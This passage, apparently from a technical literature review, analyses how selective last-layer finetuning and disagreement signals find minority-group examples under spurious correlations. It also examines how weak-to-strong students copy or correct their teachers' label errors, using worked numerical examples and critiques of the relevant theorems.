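LaBonte and colleagues also counted how many of the selected examples belonged to the worst groups. These are the two minority groups in Waterbirds, blond men in CelebA, toxic comments in CivilComments that mention an identity, and pairs in MultiNLI that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions.

| Share from the worst groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
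|---|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out data | 50% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Misclassification | 45% | 25% | 51% | 4% |
| Early-stop misclassification | 45% | 7% | 37% | 20% |
| Dropout disagreement | 55% | 13% | 13% | 3% |
| Early-stop disagreement | 67% | 2% | 24% | 4% |
| Equal groups | 50% | 25% | 25% | 33% |

Both kinds of disagreement raise the share of minority-group examples on every dataset, which LaBonte and colleagues present as the first evidence that disagreement between models can do this. But the error-based variants reach higher shares on three of the four datasets. On CelebA, blond men are about 27 times as common among the examples selected by misclassification as in the held-out data, but only about twice as common among those selected by early-stop disagreement. Early-stop disagreement must also have low recall there, because even with n at 500, a share of 2% is about 10 of the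 roughly 91 blond men in the held-out set.

Waterbirds is the only dataset where disagreement finds more minority examples than errors do, and half of its 600 held-out images already belong to the minority. A selection of 500 could be at most 60% minority, so the 67% must come from a selection of 20 or 100. That is about 1.3 times the base rate, and the maximum possible is 2 times.

These shares, except those for early-stop disagreement, may describe different runs from those in the accuracy table. LaBonte and colleagues print an accuracy next to each share, and only the accuracies for early-stop disagreement match their main results. For dropout disagreement on CivilComments, the two figures are 79% and 69.9%.

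Even so, the shares don't predict the accuracies well. On CivilComments, misclassification selects the most worst-group examples but has the lowest accuracy. On CelebA, early-stop disagreement selects hardly any blond men but has about the same accuracy as misclassification.

### Why random selection does so well

Every version of SELF balances the classes during finetuning, including the one with random selection. On some datasets this is enough to nearly balance the groups. In the CivilComments held-out data, only 11% of the comments are toxic, but 58% of these mention an identity. When toxic comments make up half of each training batch, toxic comments that mention an identity therefore make up 29%. The same calculation from the published group sizes gives:

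| Share from the worst groups | Held-out data | After balancing the classes | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25% |
| CivilComments | 6.5% | 29% | 25% |
| MultiNLI | 1.7% | 1.7% | 33% |

In Waterbirds and CivilComments, a random sample with balanced classes already contains enough minority examples, so no signal is needed to find them. Class-balanced retraining comes within 1.5 points of DFR on these two datasets. It falls well short of DFR on CelebA, where blond men are still rare after balancing, and on MultiNLI, where the three classes were already equal in size. Without class balancing, retraining gives only 41.9% on CelebA and 57.6% on CivilComments.

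LaBonte and colleagues also measured directly how much the worst group matters. They started from a held-out set with equal groups and replaced most of the worst group with other examples of the same class, keeping the total size fixed. When only 2.5% of the original worst-group examples remained, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.3% on CivilComments and from 88.7% to 61.1% on CelebA. A better detector could therefore help a great deal on CelebA but hardly at all on CivilComments.

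Random selection also beats class-balanced retraining by 6.5 points on CelebA, although blond men should be equally common in the data each method uses. Finetuning starts from the existing weights, while retraining starts again. The methods were also tuned differently. LaBonte and colleagues chose SELF's sample size and learning rate by worst-group accuracy but used fixed settings for retraining. Some of SELF's advantage over retraining may therefore not come from which examples it selects.

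The best method differs between CelebA and MultiNLI, which are the fairer tests of selection. Dropout disagreement is best on CelebA, at 5.5 points above random selection. Early-stop misclassification is best on MultiNLI, at 8.3 points above random, and it also finds by far the largest share of the worst groups there. If the aim is to find minority examples and their true labels are available, these results don't favour disagreement over errors.

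### What happens on CivilComments

JTT assumes that an early-stopped model relies on the shortcut more than the final model does. LaBonte and colleagues found the reverse on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls as training continues. The early-stopped model does relatively well on minority examples, so its errors should be a poor way to find them. Disagreement avoids this problem because, as in the earlier toy model, it works whichever model relies more on the shortcut.

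This explains how disagreement can work on CivilComments, but it doesn't fully explain why errors fail. The error-based selections contained more worst-group comments (37% and 51%) than early-stop disagreement did (24%). The problem seems to arise later, when the final layer is trained on these selections. After finetuning, the models correctly classified about 1% or less of the comments selected by the error-based variants, compared with 58% of those selected by early-stop disagreement.

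LaBonte and colleagues conclude that the misclassified examples are too difficult to fit without changing the features. They suggest that selecting by errors finds the hardest or noisiest examples, while selecting by disagreement finds those on which the models are most uncertain. This is plausible for CivilComments, but the MultiNLI results count against it. On MultiNLI, as on CivilComments, the models got almost none of the error-selected examples right after finetuning, yet the error-based variants had the highest worst-group accuracy, above DFR. Perhaps a small shift of the decision boundary helps other minority examples before it corrects any of the selected ones.

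Early-stop disagreement also scores slightly below random selection on CivilComments. Its success there may have come only from choosing examples the final layer could learn from and then balancing the classes.

### The theorem about disagreement

LaBonte and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear model, that disagreement is higher on minority examples. Let u(x) be a core feature, whose sign always gives the true class, and let v(x) be the shortcut feature. On majority examples u and v have the same sign, and on minority examples they have opposite signs. Both models have the form

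f(x) = α · u(x) + β · v(x) + other features

where α and β are the weights on the core feature and the shortcut. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- Both models have the same features and differ only in α and β.
- The sum α + β is the same in both, so a model that relies less on the shortcut relies more on the core feature by the same amount.
- Each model gives the positive class a probability of (κ · f(x) + 1)/2, where κ is a positive constant.
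- The comparison is between a minority and a majority example with the same class and with features of the same size.

Write Δβ for the difference between the two models' shortcut weights. Because α + β is fixed, the core weights differ by −Δβ, and the other features cancel. The two predicted probabilities then differ by

(κ/2) · |Δβ| · |u(x) − v(x)|

Let c and d be the sizes of the core and shortcut features. On the majority example the two have the same sign, so |u − v| is |c − d|. On the minority example they have opposite signs, so it is c + d. Subtracting one from the other gives the theorem:

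disagreement on minority − disagreement on majority = κ · |Δβ| · min(c, d)

This is positive whenever the two models differ in their shortcut weights. For example, if κ = Δβ = 0.5, c = 1 and d = 0.8, the probabilities differ by 0.225 on the minority example and 0.025 on the majority one. The formula uses only the size of Δβ, so the result holds whichever model relies more on the shortcut.

The most important assumption is that α + β is the same in both models. If the early-stopped model is instead less confident, with both weights half as large as in the final model, the outputs differ by half of α · u + β · v. With both final weights at 1 and the same features as before, this difference is 0.9 on the majority example and 0.1 on the minority one, so disagreement would pick out the majority. LaBonte and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that early stopping makes little difference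 to accuracy on ordinary test data. But similar accuracy doesn't show that the sums are equal, because halving both weights, with the other features absent, wouldn't change any predicted class.

The theorem also compares only matched pairs. A majority image with a very clear bird, with c at 3 and d at 0.5, gives a disagreement of 2.5, which is larger than the 1.8 for the minority example above. SELF ranks all the examples together, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that minority examples will rank highest. The theorem doesn't cover mislabelled examples or majority images whose core feature points to the wrong class. It also covers only selection, so it doesn't imply that finetuning on the selected examples will help.

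The choice of disagreement measure also affected accuracy on some datasets. The theorem uses total variation distance, which for two classes is the absolute difference between the two models' probabilities for either class. When LaBonte and colleagues replaced KL divergence with this distance in SELF, worst-group accuracy changed little on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but it fell from 83.9% to 72.9% on CelebA and from 70.7% to 66.3% on MultiNLI, the two datasets where selection matters most. On CelebA, total variation distance did worse than random selection.

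### Why retraining the final layer helps

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues trained a network on 95% of the training data, then retrained its final layer on the other 5%, with balanced classes in both stages. Compared with training on all the data at once, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments and from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA. They called this result a "free lunch". Both parts of the data had the same group imbalance, so the reason for the gain was unclear.

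LaBonte and Muthukumar, who co-wrote the SELF paper, returned to the question with other colleagues in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). They first suspected that the features of the training examples collapse towards a single point for each class, an effect known as neural collapse, and that majority examples largely determine where this point lies. Held-out examples wouldn't collapse this way, so a final layer fitted to them might find a fairer boundary, the one that leaves the widest margin between the classes.

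Their measurements went against this idea. The features did not collapse even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The retrained final layer was still some way from the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin was only weakly related to its accuracy.

They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the two stages, from 1:20 to 1:1, while keeping the amount of data in each stage fixed. Retraining the final layer clearly improved on standard training only when the held-out set had a better ratio than the training set. The retrained model also performed much like a standard model whose whole training set had the held-out set's ratio. The average correlation between the two models' accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. It was weaker on CelebA, where one of the five coefficients was 0.35.

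Hill and colleagues attribute most of the free lunch to a weak baseline. Balancing classes by repeatedly sampling the smaller one can lower worst-group accuracy when the whole network is training, as it does on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining only the final layer avoids this problem, but standard training with a better way of balancing the classes does about as well in most cases. SELF's large lead over standard training on CivilComments is therefore partly due to the weak baseline.

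Zhang (2025), in the Georgia Tech master's thesis *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, also credits better group balance in the held-out set. Zhang co-wrote the paper with Hill, so the thesis isn't independent confirmation. Zhang adds that the features of minority groups tend to vary more along their main direction than those of majority groups, which may be a separate reason for the lower accuracy on minority groups.

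Experiments on artificial data show more clearly how better balance changes the final layer. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s, where one rule determines the label and a simpler rule, the shortcut, usually agrees with it. The networks developed largely separate sets of neurons for the two rules. The shortcut neurons remained even after the network had learned the true rule, and retraining the final layer on balanced data mainly reduced the weights on those neurons.

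Their analysis shows why balance matters. Let ρ be the share of examples on which the shortcut is right, and let a and s be the strengths with which the model follows the true rule and the shortcut. The average loss is

−ρ · log σ(a + s) − (1 − ρ) · log σ(a − s)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If a is held at 3 and ρ is 0.95, the loss is lowest with s at about 1.6. So a model that already knows the true rule still gains from following the shortcut, because the extra confidence on majority examples outweighs the cost on the minority. With ρ at 0.5, the best value of s is zero.

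Group balance is therefore the best-supported explanation of why last-layer retraining helps, and Hill and colleagues list SELF's use of disagreement among the ways to improve that balance. This explanation fits early-stop disagreement less well on CelebA, where blond men make up only 2% of the selected examples. Hill and colleagues allow that the particular examples selected may matter in a few cases. LaBonte and colleagues had already asked which signal would do better if both selections had the same group balance. Testing this would separate the effect of group balance from the effect of the particular examples.

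### Methods that followed

Several related methods have gone back to the true label as their signal. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which appeared in the same year as SELF, keeps all the held-out examples and gives each a weight proportional to

exp(−γ · p) ÷ (number of held-out examples in its class)

where p is the probability that the trained model gives to the true label. With γ at 4, an example at p = 0.10 has about 34 times the weight of one from the same class at p = 0.98. With γ at zero, the method reduces to class-balanced retraining, and Hill and colleagues attribute its success to the better group balance that the weights produce.

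*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) selects equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class. The high-loss examples are often from the minority and the low-loss ones mostly from the majority, so the combined set can be close to balanced. Misclassification SELF selects only high-loss examples, which can include too many from the minority, as with the 51% share on CivilComments. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) instead lets the final layer change only in a few directions, which depend on the probabilities the original model gives to the true labels.

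The early-stopped model is a weak point for both errors and disagreement. Qiu and colleagues tested JTT and a similar method on data where the shortcut is not much simpler than the true rule, so networks learn both at the same time. The overlap between the flagged examples and the true minority (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) stayed below 0.5, and giving the flagged examples extra weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. They didn't test disagreement, but it could have the same problem. If a network's relative reliance on the shortcut barely changes during training, Δβ is close to zero and the early and final models are unlikely to disagree on minority examples in particular.

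## What changes when the labels come from a weaker model?

Just Train Twice (JTT) and selective last-layer finetuning both end by training on correctly labeled examples. In weak-to-strong training, the labels come from a weaker teacher model, and most of its labels on minority examples may be wrong. This changes which examples a signal flags and which ways of using those examples help.

### Why extra weight can backfire

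Extra weight on a wrong weak label trains the student towards the wrong answer, and the push is strongest when the student was right. For the usual classification loss, each example changes the student's score for "waterbird" by an amount proportional to

λ · (ỹ − p)

where p is the probability that the student gives to "waterbird", λ is the example's weight, and ỹ is 1 if the weak label is "waterbird" and 0 if it is "landbird".

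Suppose the teacher has labelled a waterbird in a forest "landbird". If the student gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9, the push is −0.9λ, away from the right answer. If the student repeats the teacher's mistake and gives "waterbird" only 0.1, the push is −0.1λ. Even with equal weights, training therefore pushes away from the right answer nine times as hard when the student is right as when it is wrong. Giving the disputed example a weight of 20 raises the ratio to 180.

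Weak labels also change what an error set contains. A first model that has learned only the shortcut flags images whose weak label contradicts the background. It misses a waterbird on land that the teacher labelled "landbird", but flags a waterbird on water with the same label, even though that is a majority image. JTT run on weak labels would therefore tend to find only the minority images that the teacher labelled correctly, mixed with mislabelled majority images.

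### A worked example

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs in two classes, and 500 of them belong to the minority. The teacher is right on 95% of the majority and 40% of the minority, and the student is right on 97% and 60%. These figures are invented. Suppose also that the two models' errors are independent within each group, so the student is no more likely to be wrong where the teacher is wrong. The expected counts are:

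| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,754 | 120 |
| Teacher wrong, student right | 461 | 180 |
| Teacher right, student wrong | 271 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 14 | 120 |

The two middle rows are the disagreement set. It contains about 992 inputs, of which 260 belong to the minority, so precision is 26% and recall is 52%. The minority is about five times as common in this set as in the full dataset. Of the 260 minority inputs, 180 have wrong weak labels and 80 have right ones. Disagreement misses 120 minority inputs on which both models give the same wrong answer.

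If true labels were available, the same student's error set would have 485 inputs, 200 of them from the minority (41% precision, 40% recall). Disagreement finds more of the minority in this example, but about 65% of the weak labels it flags are wrong, while every label in the error set is right.

A model that uses only the background would do worse with weak labels. It would flag the 475 mislabelled majority inputs and the 200 correctly labelled minority inputs, 675 in total. It would miss all 300 minority inputs that the teacher got wrong.

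### Four uses of a flagged example

Someone with a list of flagged examples could give them extra weight, drop them, replace their weak labels with the student's answers, or request true labels. For the worked example, these choices give the following training sets. The row for extra weight uses a weight of 20 and counts each example by its weight.

| Use of the 992 flagged inputs | Wrong labels, all data | Minority share of data | Right labels, minority |
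|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 7.8% | 5.0% | 40% |
| Give extra weight | 45% | 19% | 32% |
| Drop | 1.5% | 2.7% | 50% |
| Relabel with student's answer | 4.9% | 5.0% | 60% |
| Request true labels | 1.3% | 5.0% | 76% |

Extra weight makes the minority group nearly four times as prominent, which is the purpose of JTT. But it also raises the share of wrong labels from 8% to 45% and makes the minority labels less accurate.

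Dropping the flagged inputs removes most of the wrong labels. It also removes half of the minority-group inputs, including 80 that the teacher had labelled correctly. The remaining data gives a student less training signal against the shortcut, because only 120 of about 9,000 inputs are correctly labelled minority-group examples.

Relabelling corrects 180 minority labels and makes 80 others wrong. With two classes, changing the labels where the models disagree gives every input the student's own answer, because the models already agreed on the rest. Training the same student on its own answers is unlikely to teach it much, so the improvement from 40% to 60% is over the teacher, not the student.

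Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, avoid this problem by getting new labels from the strong model before training it on any weak ones. They put several weakly labelled examples into the model's prompt, add a new input, and use the model's answer as the new label. They relabel all the remaining inputs this way, without first looking for disagreement. In one example, a small model, answering in a pirate's voice, said that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5, prompted with other weak labels in the same voice, kept the voice but correctly named Paul Newman.

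It is less clear that this would work for a spurious correlation. Somerstep and colleagues' theory assumes that the teacher isn't biased towards any other concept the strong model knows. On Waterbirds, "name the background" is probably such a concept, and a teacher that relies on backgrounds is biased towards it. The examples in the prompt could then suggest the shortcut to the strong model.

Requesting true labels, as in selective last-layer finetuning, gives the best result in the table, but it takes 992 labels to correct 180 minority errors. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen inputs would correct about 30. Once the flagged inputs have true labels, it is safe to give them extra weight again. With a weight of 20, about 98% of the weighted minority labels would be correct.

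An experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that true labels can be useful even after a strong model has trained on weak ones. On some of their language tasks, they fine-tuned a strong model on weak labels, then used true labels to fit a linear classifier to its features. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the original model's features and 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on true labels. So training on weak labels had made the right answer easier to extract from the features. However, Burns and colleagues did not use disagreement to choose which examples received true labels, and they did not measure accuracy by group.

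### When the student copies the teacher's mistakes

Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because the student learned from the teacher's labels. Suppose instead that the student copies all of the teacher's correct labels and corrects four-fifths of the teacher's errors on majority-group examples, but only one-fifth of those on minority-group examples. This would be plausible if the majority-group errors were scattered and the minority-group errors followed the background.

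The disagreement set now contains 440 inputs, 380 from the majority and 60 from the minority. Precision falls to 14% and recall to 12%. The student is right on 99% of the majority and 52% of the minority, which is not much worse than before, but 240 minority errors now fall outside the disagreement set.

Every flagged weak label is wrong in this case, so giving the flagged inputs a weight of 20 lowers the share of correct minority labels from 40% to 12%. Dropping them instead raises it to 45%, and relabelling them raises it to 52%. True labels also give 52%, because the student was already right on all 440 inputs. Among the teacher's minority errors, the signal finds only those the student has already corrected, so it misses the minority examples on which the student needs help.

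### How much do students copy?

Burns and colleagues measured this in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family. After ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, the student and teacher gave the same answer on a large share of test inputs, often noticeably larger than the share the teacher got right. They found this on language tasks, chess puzzles and the prediction of which chatbot replies people prefer, with students and teachers of all sizes. The comparison is informative because

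agreement − teacher accuracy = shared errors − new errors

where shared errors are the inputs on which both models give the same wrong answer, and new errors are those that only the student gets wrong. High agreement therefore means that shared errors outnumber new ones. In the worked example, the teacher's accuracy is 92.3%. Agreement is 90.1% when errors are independent and 95.6% when the student copies, so the copying version is closer to what Burns and colleagues saw.

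Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. An auxiliary loss that rewards the student's confidence in its own answers reduced copying further.

Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often peaked well before the end of the first epoch and then fell. Burns and colleagues report how much of the accuracy gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on true labels the student closes. On the language tasks, using true labels to choose the best stopping point raised this share by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training. Using weak labels to choose it raised the share by only about 5 points. An earlier version of the student may therefore detect wrong labels better, but choosing that version without true labels is difficult.

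The type of error also matters. In an experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues gave the teacher only some of a language model's features and the student all of them, so the student could reproduce any label the teacher gave. The student improved very little on its teacher. When they replaced the weak labels with randomly flipped true labels of the same accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the labels of a teacher with 300 features, the student was about as accurate as that teacher without the added errors, because it had removed the random errors but kept most of the systematic ones.

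This experiment supports the copying version of the worked example, because mistakes that follow the background are also systematic, although it did not involve minority groups. In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying very easy by writing the weak label into each prompt. The share of the gap that the student closed fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

Later work has repeated the basic result and examined which errors the student copies. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, found that students consistently outperformed their teachers on 21 language datasets. In 2025, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested whether the similarity between teacher and student before training predicts the student's gain, using 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites that work as evidence that gains depend on how complementary the two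 models' knowledge is, not only on their accuracy.

According to *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student copies the teacher's errors when its own main features can express them and the teacher's main features don't cover them. A student that represents both birds and backgrounds could easily express a rule that labels waterbirds on land as landbirds, so it might well copy that error.

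Liu, Dong and Lei come closest to addressing minority groups. In their theory, the student always outperforms its teacher if it has enough weak labels and the minority fraction is the same in the teacher's labelled data (η_ℓ) and the student's unlabelled data (η_u). If the fractions differ, the student may fail to improve however many weak labels it has, and the gain tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows. The theory predicts when the student improves, but not which examples the student and teacher would disagree on.

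A brief search of preprints found no study that reports precision and recall by group for disagreement between a student and its weak labels, though one may exist. Overall agreement can't replace these figures. At 95.6% agreement, the student and the weak labels differ on 440 of 10,000 inputs, but all 440 could be majority-group examples.

### What total disagreement guarantees

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with it. Their theorem covers tasks where the answer is a number. Let f* be the true function, w the teacher and s the student, and let d(f, g) be the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs. Then

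d(w, f*) − d(s, f*) ≥ d(s, w)

The left side is the student's gain over its teacher, and the right side is their disagreement, or misfit.

The theorem assumes that the student is the closest function to the teacher within some set, that this set contains f*, and that it is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. Fitting a linear final layer meets the convexity condition. The proof starts from the identity

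d(w, f*) = d(s, f*) + d(s, w) + 2 · average of (f* − s)(s − w)

The last term can't be negative, so the inequality follows. If that term were negative, moving s slightly towards f* would bring it closer to w, and the new function would still be in the set because the set is convex. But s is already the closest function in the set to w.

In experiments on artificial data, molecules and text, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain over its teacher roughly equaled the misfit, or disagreement, between them. When they swapped the models on artificial data, so that the student had the poorer features, the misfit instead matched how much worse the student was than its teacher. This also happened without a swap when they pre-trained both models on very little data, because the larger model then learned the poorer features. The same amount of disagreement can therefore accompany an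 improvement or a decline.

The theorem doesn't show which group improves, even when its assumptions hold. Suppose the true class u and the background v are each coded as +1 or −1, and the student predicts α·u + β·v. Suppose also that it learns from the teacher in the worked example, whose errors are unpredictable within each group. The best-fitting student reproduces the average weak label in each group, which is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times the true class on the majority and 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.2 times on the minority. This gives α = 0.35 and β = 0.55, so the student follows the background whenever it conflicts with the bird.

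This student's overall accuracy is 95%, up from the teacher's 92.3%, and its squared error is lower than the teacher's by an amount equal to its misfit. But its accuracy on the minority is zero, compared with the teacher's 40%. Its squared error on the minority is still lower, 1.44 compared with 2.40, because its wrong answers are less extreme than the teacher's. About four-fifths of the total reduction in squared error comes from the majority.

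The student disagrees with its weak labels on the same 675 inputs that a background-only model would flag. All 200 minority inputs among them have correct weak labels, so relabelling or dropping them would leave no correct minority labels. Giving them extra weight would raise the correct share of minority labels to 93% by weight, but just over half of the majority labels, by weight, would then be wrong. Precision (30%) and recall (40%) are both higher than when the student copies its teacher's errors, yet relabelling helps in that case and does great harm in this one. Agreement, at 93.3%, is again higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the pattern that Burns and colleagues found doesn't rule out a student like this.

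In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the theorem to classification. Their student minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(s‖w), with student and teacher in the reverse of their usual order. It also averages the outputs of k classifiers to make the set of possible students closer to convex. The cross-entropy loss then falls by at least KL(s‖w) minus an error term that shrinks as 1/√k. They point out that lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

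On real language and image datasets, larger students had more misfit and lower test loss, as expected. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, the opposite of what the theorem predicts. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the discrepancy to the theorem's assumption that the student can represent the true function exactly. The results fitted the theory better when they compared both models with the best student trained on true labels instead of with the true labels. However, a model trained on true labels can still be wrong on most of a minority group, so this comparison could hide those errors.

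*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticises the same assumption and gives a bound with a residual term ε:

student error ≤ teacher error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit guarantees an improvement only if it exceeds ε. The residual disappears if the student's predictions match a particular average over possible teachers, but this average generally can't be computed in practice.

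### Can correct labels spread to the minority?

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) offers another theory, in which a student could correct weak labels by treating similar examples alike. If the student is right about a correctly labelled image and gives the same answer throughout its neighbourhood of similar images, it will also be right about any mislabelled image of the same class in that neighbourhood.

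For this to work, correctly labelled images need enough mislabelled neighbours. The theory calls this expansion and measures it by a constant c. Any large enough set of correctly labelled images in a class must have neighbours among the mislabelled ones, and these neighbours must make up at least c times as large a share of the mislabelled images as the set does of the correctly labelled ones. If α is the share of wrong weak labels in the class, and the student always gives neighbours the same answer, its error satisfies

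student error ≤ (disagreement − α(2c′ − 1)) ÷ (1 − 2c′α)

where c′ = c ÷ (1 − α + cα), and disagreement is the share of the class on which the student contradicts its weak labels. If c is zero, the bound is simply disagreement plus α, which is always true and so guarantees no correction.

On Waterbirds, the result depends on which images count as neighbours. Cropping a photograph or changing its colours doesn't turn a forest into a lake, so suppose that waterbirds are neighbours only if they share a background. With the accuracies from the worked example, the teacher mislabels about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water and 34 of the 56 on land, or 7.8% of the class. The correctly labelled waterbirds on water can reach only the 53 mislabelled images that share their background, so c is at most about 0.62.

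A student that answers by the background alone disagrees with 6.8% of the weak labels in this class, and with c at 0.62 the bound limits its error to 5.0%. That is lower than the teacher's 7.8%, but waterbirds on land make up exactly 5.0% of the class, so the student can satisfy the bound while getting all of them wrong.

Applying the theorem to the waterbirds on land alone doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem can't guarantee a full correction in a group where most of the weak labels are wrong. If α is the share of weak labels that are wrong, the student can disagree with at most a share 1 − α of them, and usually slightly less. In this group 60% of the labels are wrong, so the limit is 40%, but a student that classified every image correctly would disagree with 60%.

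Neighbourhoods that cross backgrounds would help. One could create them by pasting each bird onto other backgrounds, but this requires knowing what the shortcut is. They might also form without this step if the student's features represent a bird similarly on any background. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on a similar idea, that students learn most from "overlap" examples, which contain both an easy pattern that the teacher can use and a harder one that only the student can use. Waterbirds on water fit this description, because the background lets the teacher label them correctly and the student can learn what the bird looks like. But in waterbirds on land, the easy pattern points to the wrong class, so the student must also give the bird more weight than the background to correct their labels.

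## What does a strong student's confidence reveal about its weak labels?

A disagreement between a student and its weak label doesn't show which of them is wrong, but the student's confidence could help. Burns and colleagues used confidence to help the student keep its answers when they conflicted with the weak labels, while Liu, Dong and Lei used it to choose which weak labels to keep.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

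Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards a student for being confident in its own answers. For two classes, the loss on one example is

L = (1 − α) · CE(s, w) + α · CE(s, ŝ)

where CE is the usual cross-entropy loss. In the bird example, s is the probability that the student gives to "waterbird", w is the probability that the teacher gives to it, and ŝ is the student's answer rounded to 1 or 0, depending on whether s is above a threshold. The weight α controls how much the student's own answer counts. The sum is the same as a single cross-entropy loss with a blended target:

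target = (1 − α) · w + α · ŝ

As before, the push on the student's score for "waterbird" is proportional to the target minus s.

Suppose the teacher is certain that a waterbird in a forest is a landbird (w = 0), while the student gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 (s = 0.9). In ordinary fine-tuning, the target is 0 and the push is −0.9. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.75 and the push is only −0.15. The push reaches zero when s falls to 0.75, so the student loses some confidence but still answers "waterbird".

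Burns and colleagues set α to 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. When α is above 0.5, the student's rounded answer outweighs any contrary weak label. At 0.5, it outweighs a contrary label unless the teacher is fully certain, in which case the two tie. Burns and colleagues also raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student's answers gained influence only after some training on the weak labels.

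The loss helped most when the student was much larger than its teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share of the accuracy gap closed by the student from about 25% to nearly 80% across 22 language tasks. In a few of the most successful cases, students' answers matched the true labels more often than the weak labels they had trained on. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

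Tests on smaller models have found modest effects. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a model with half a billion parameters. The auxiliary loss beat cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI estimates that the curves from Burns and colleagues also show little effect at this size. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement for GPT-2 students on a task about harmless replies, with α set to 0.2.

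### When the confident answer is the shortcut

The blended target preserves the student's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Suppose the teacher correctly labels the waterbird in the forest, so w is 1, but the student follows the background and s is 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning would push the student towards the right answer with a strength of 0.9. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 and the push is 0.15. The push reaches zero when s is 0.25, so the student keeps relying on the background and still answers "landbird" despite the correct label.

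What the student has learned by the time α becomes large therefore determines which answers the loss protects. If networks fit the easy pattern first, the student could well have learned the background by then. Students can pick up an easy error quickly. When Burns and colleagues flipped the true labels of the longest prompts, keeping the overall error rate equal to a real teacher's, students overfitted to these errors much faster than to the real teacher's. When they wrote the weak label into every prompt, even students trained with the auxiliary loss closed only about 5% of the gap on average.

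The threshold can also cause errors when classes are unbalanced. Burns and colleagues chose it so that exactly half of each batch rounds to 1, which suits their balanced classes. In the original Waterbirds training data, only 23% of the images show waterbirds, so the same rule would round at least 27% of all images to the wrong class. Landbirds on water would probably be among them. Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the class shares from the weak labels when the classes are unbalanced, but a biased teacher may get those shares wrong too. They also report poor results from related confidence losses on highly unbalanced data.

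All this shows only that entrenchment can happen. Burns and colleagues didn't measure accuracy on minority groups, but Liu, Dong and Lei later tested the auxiliary loss on Waterbirds for comparison with their own method.

### Enhanced-W2S

The method of Liu, Dong and Lei, which they call Enhanced-W2S, appeared in a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the strong student on all the weak labels.
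2. Rank the examples by the entropy of the student's predictions and keep the fraction p with the lowest entropy.
3. Retrain the student on the weak labels of these examples, using generalised cross-entropy.

No step uses group annotations. Just Train Twice gives difficult examples extra weight, whereas Enhanced-W2S discards the examples its first student is unsure about. Enhanced-W2S uses the student's confidence only to select examples, and still retrains on the teacher's labels.

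The motivation is the theoretical result that the student's gain tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows, where η_u is the minority share in the student's data and η_ℓ is the minority share in the weak model's data. Suppose η_ℓ is 0.05 and η_u is 0.5. If a filter lowered η_u to 0.2, the squared gap would fall from 0.2025 to 0.0225, a ninth of its original value. To do this, the filter would have to remove minority examples.

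### Generalised cross-entropy with weak labels

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, designed the loss for datasets in which some labels are wrong. The formula is the one given earlier, (1 − π^q) / q, but π is now the probability that the student gives to the weak label. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log π. At q = 1 it becomes 1 − π, which is mean absolute error up to a constant factor. For two classes, the push on the student's score towards the weak label is 1 − π with cross-entropy and π^q · (1 − π) with the generalised loss. With q at 0.7, the two compare as follows:

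| Student's probability for the weak label | Cross-entropy loss | Generalised loss | Cross-entropy push | Generalised push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
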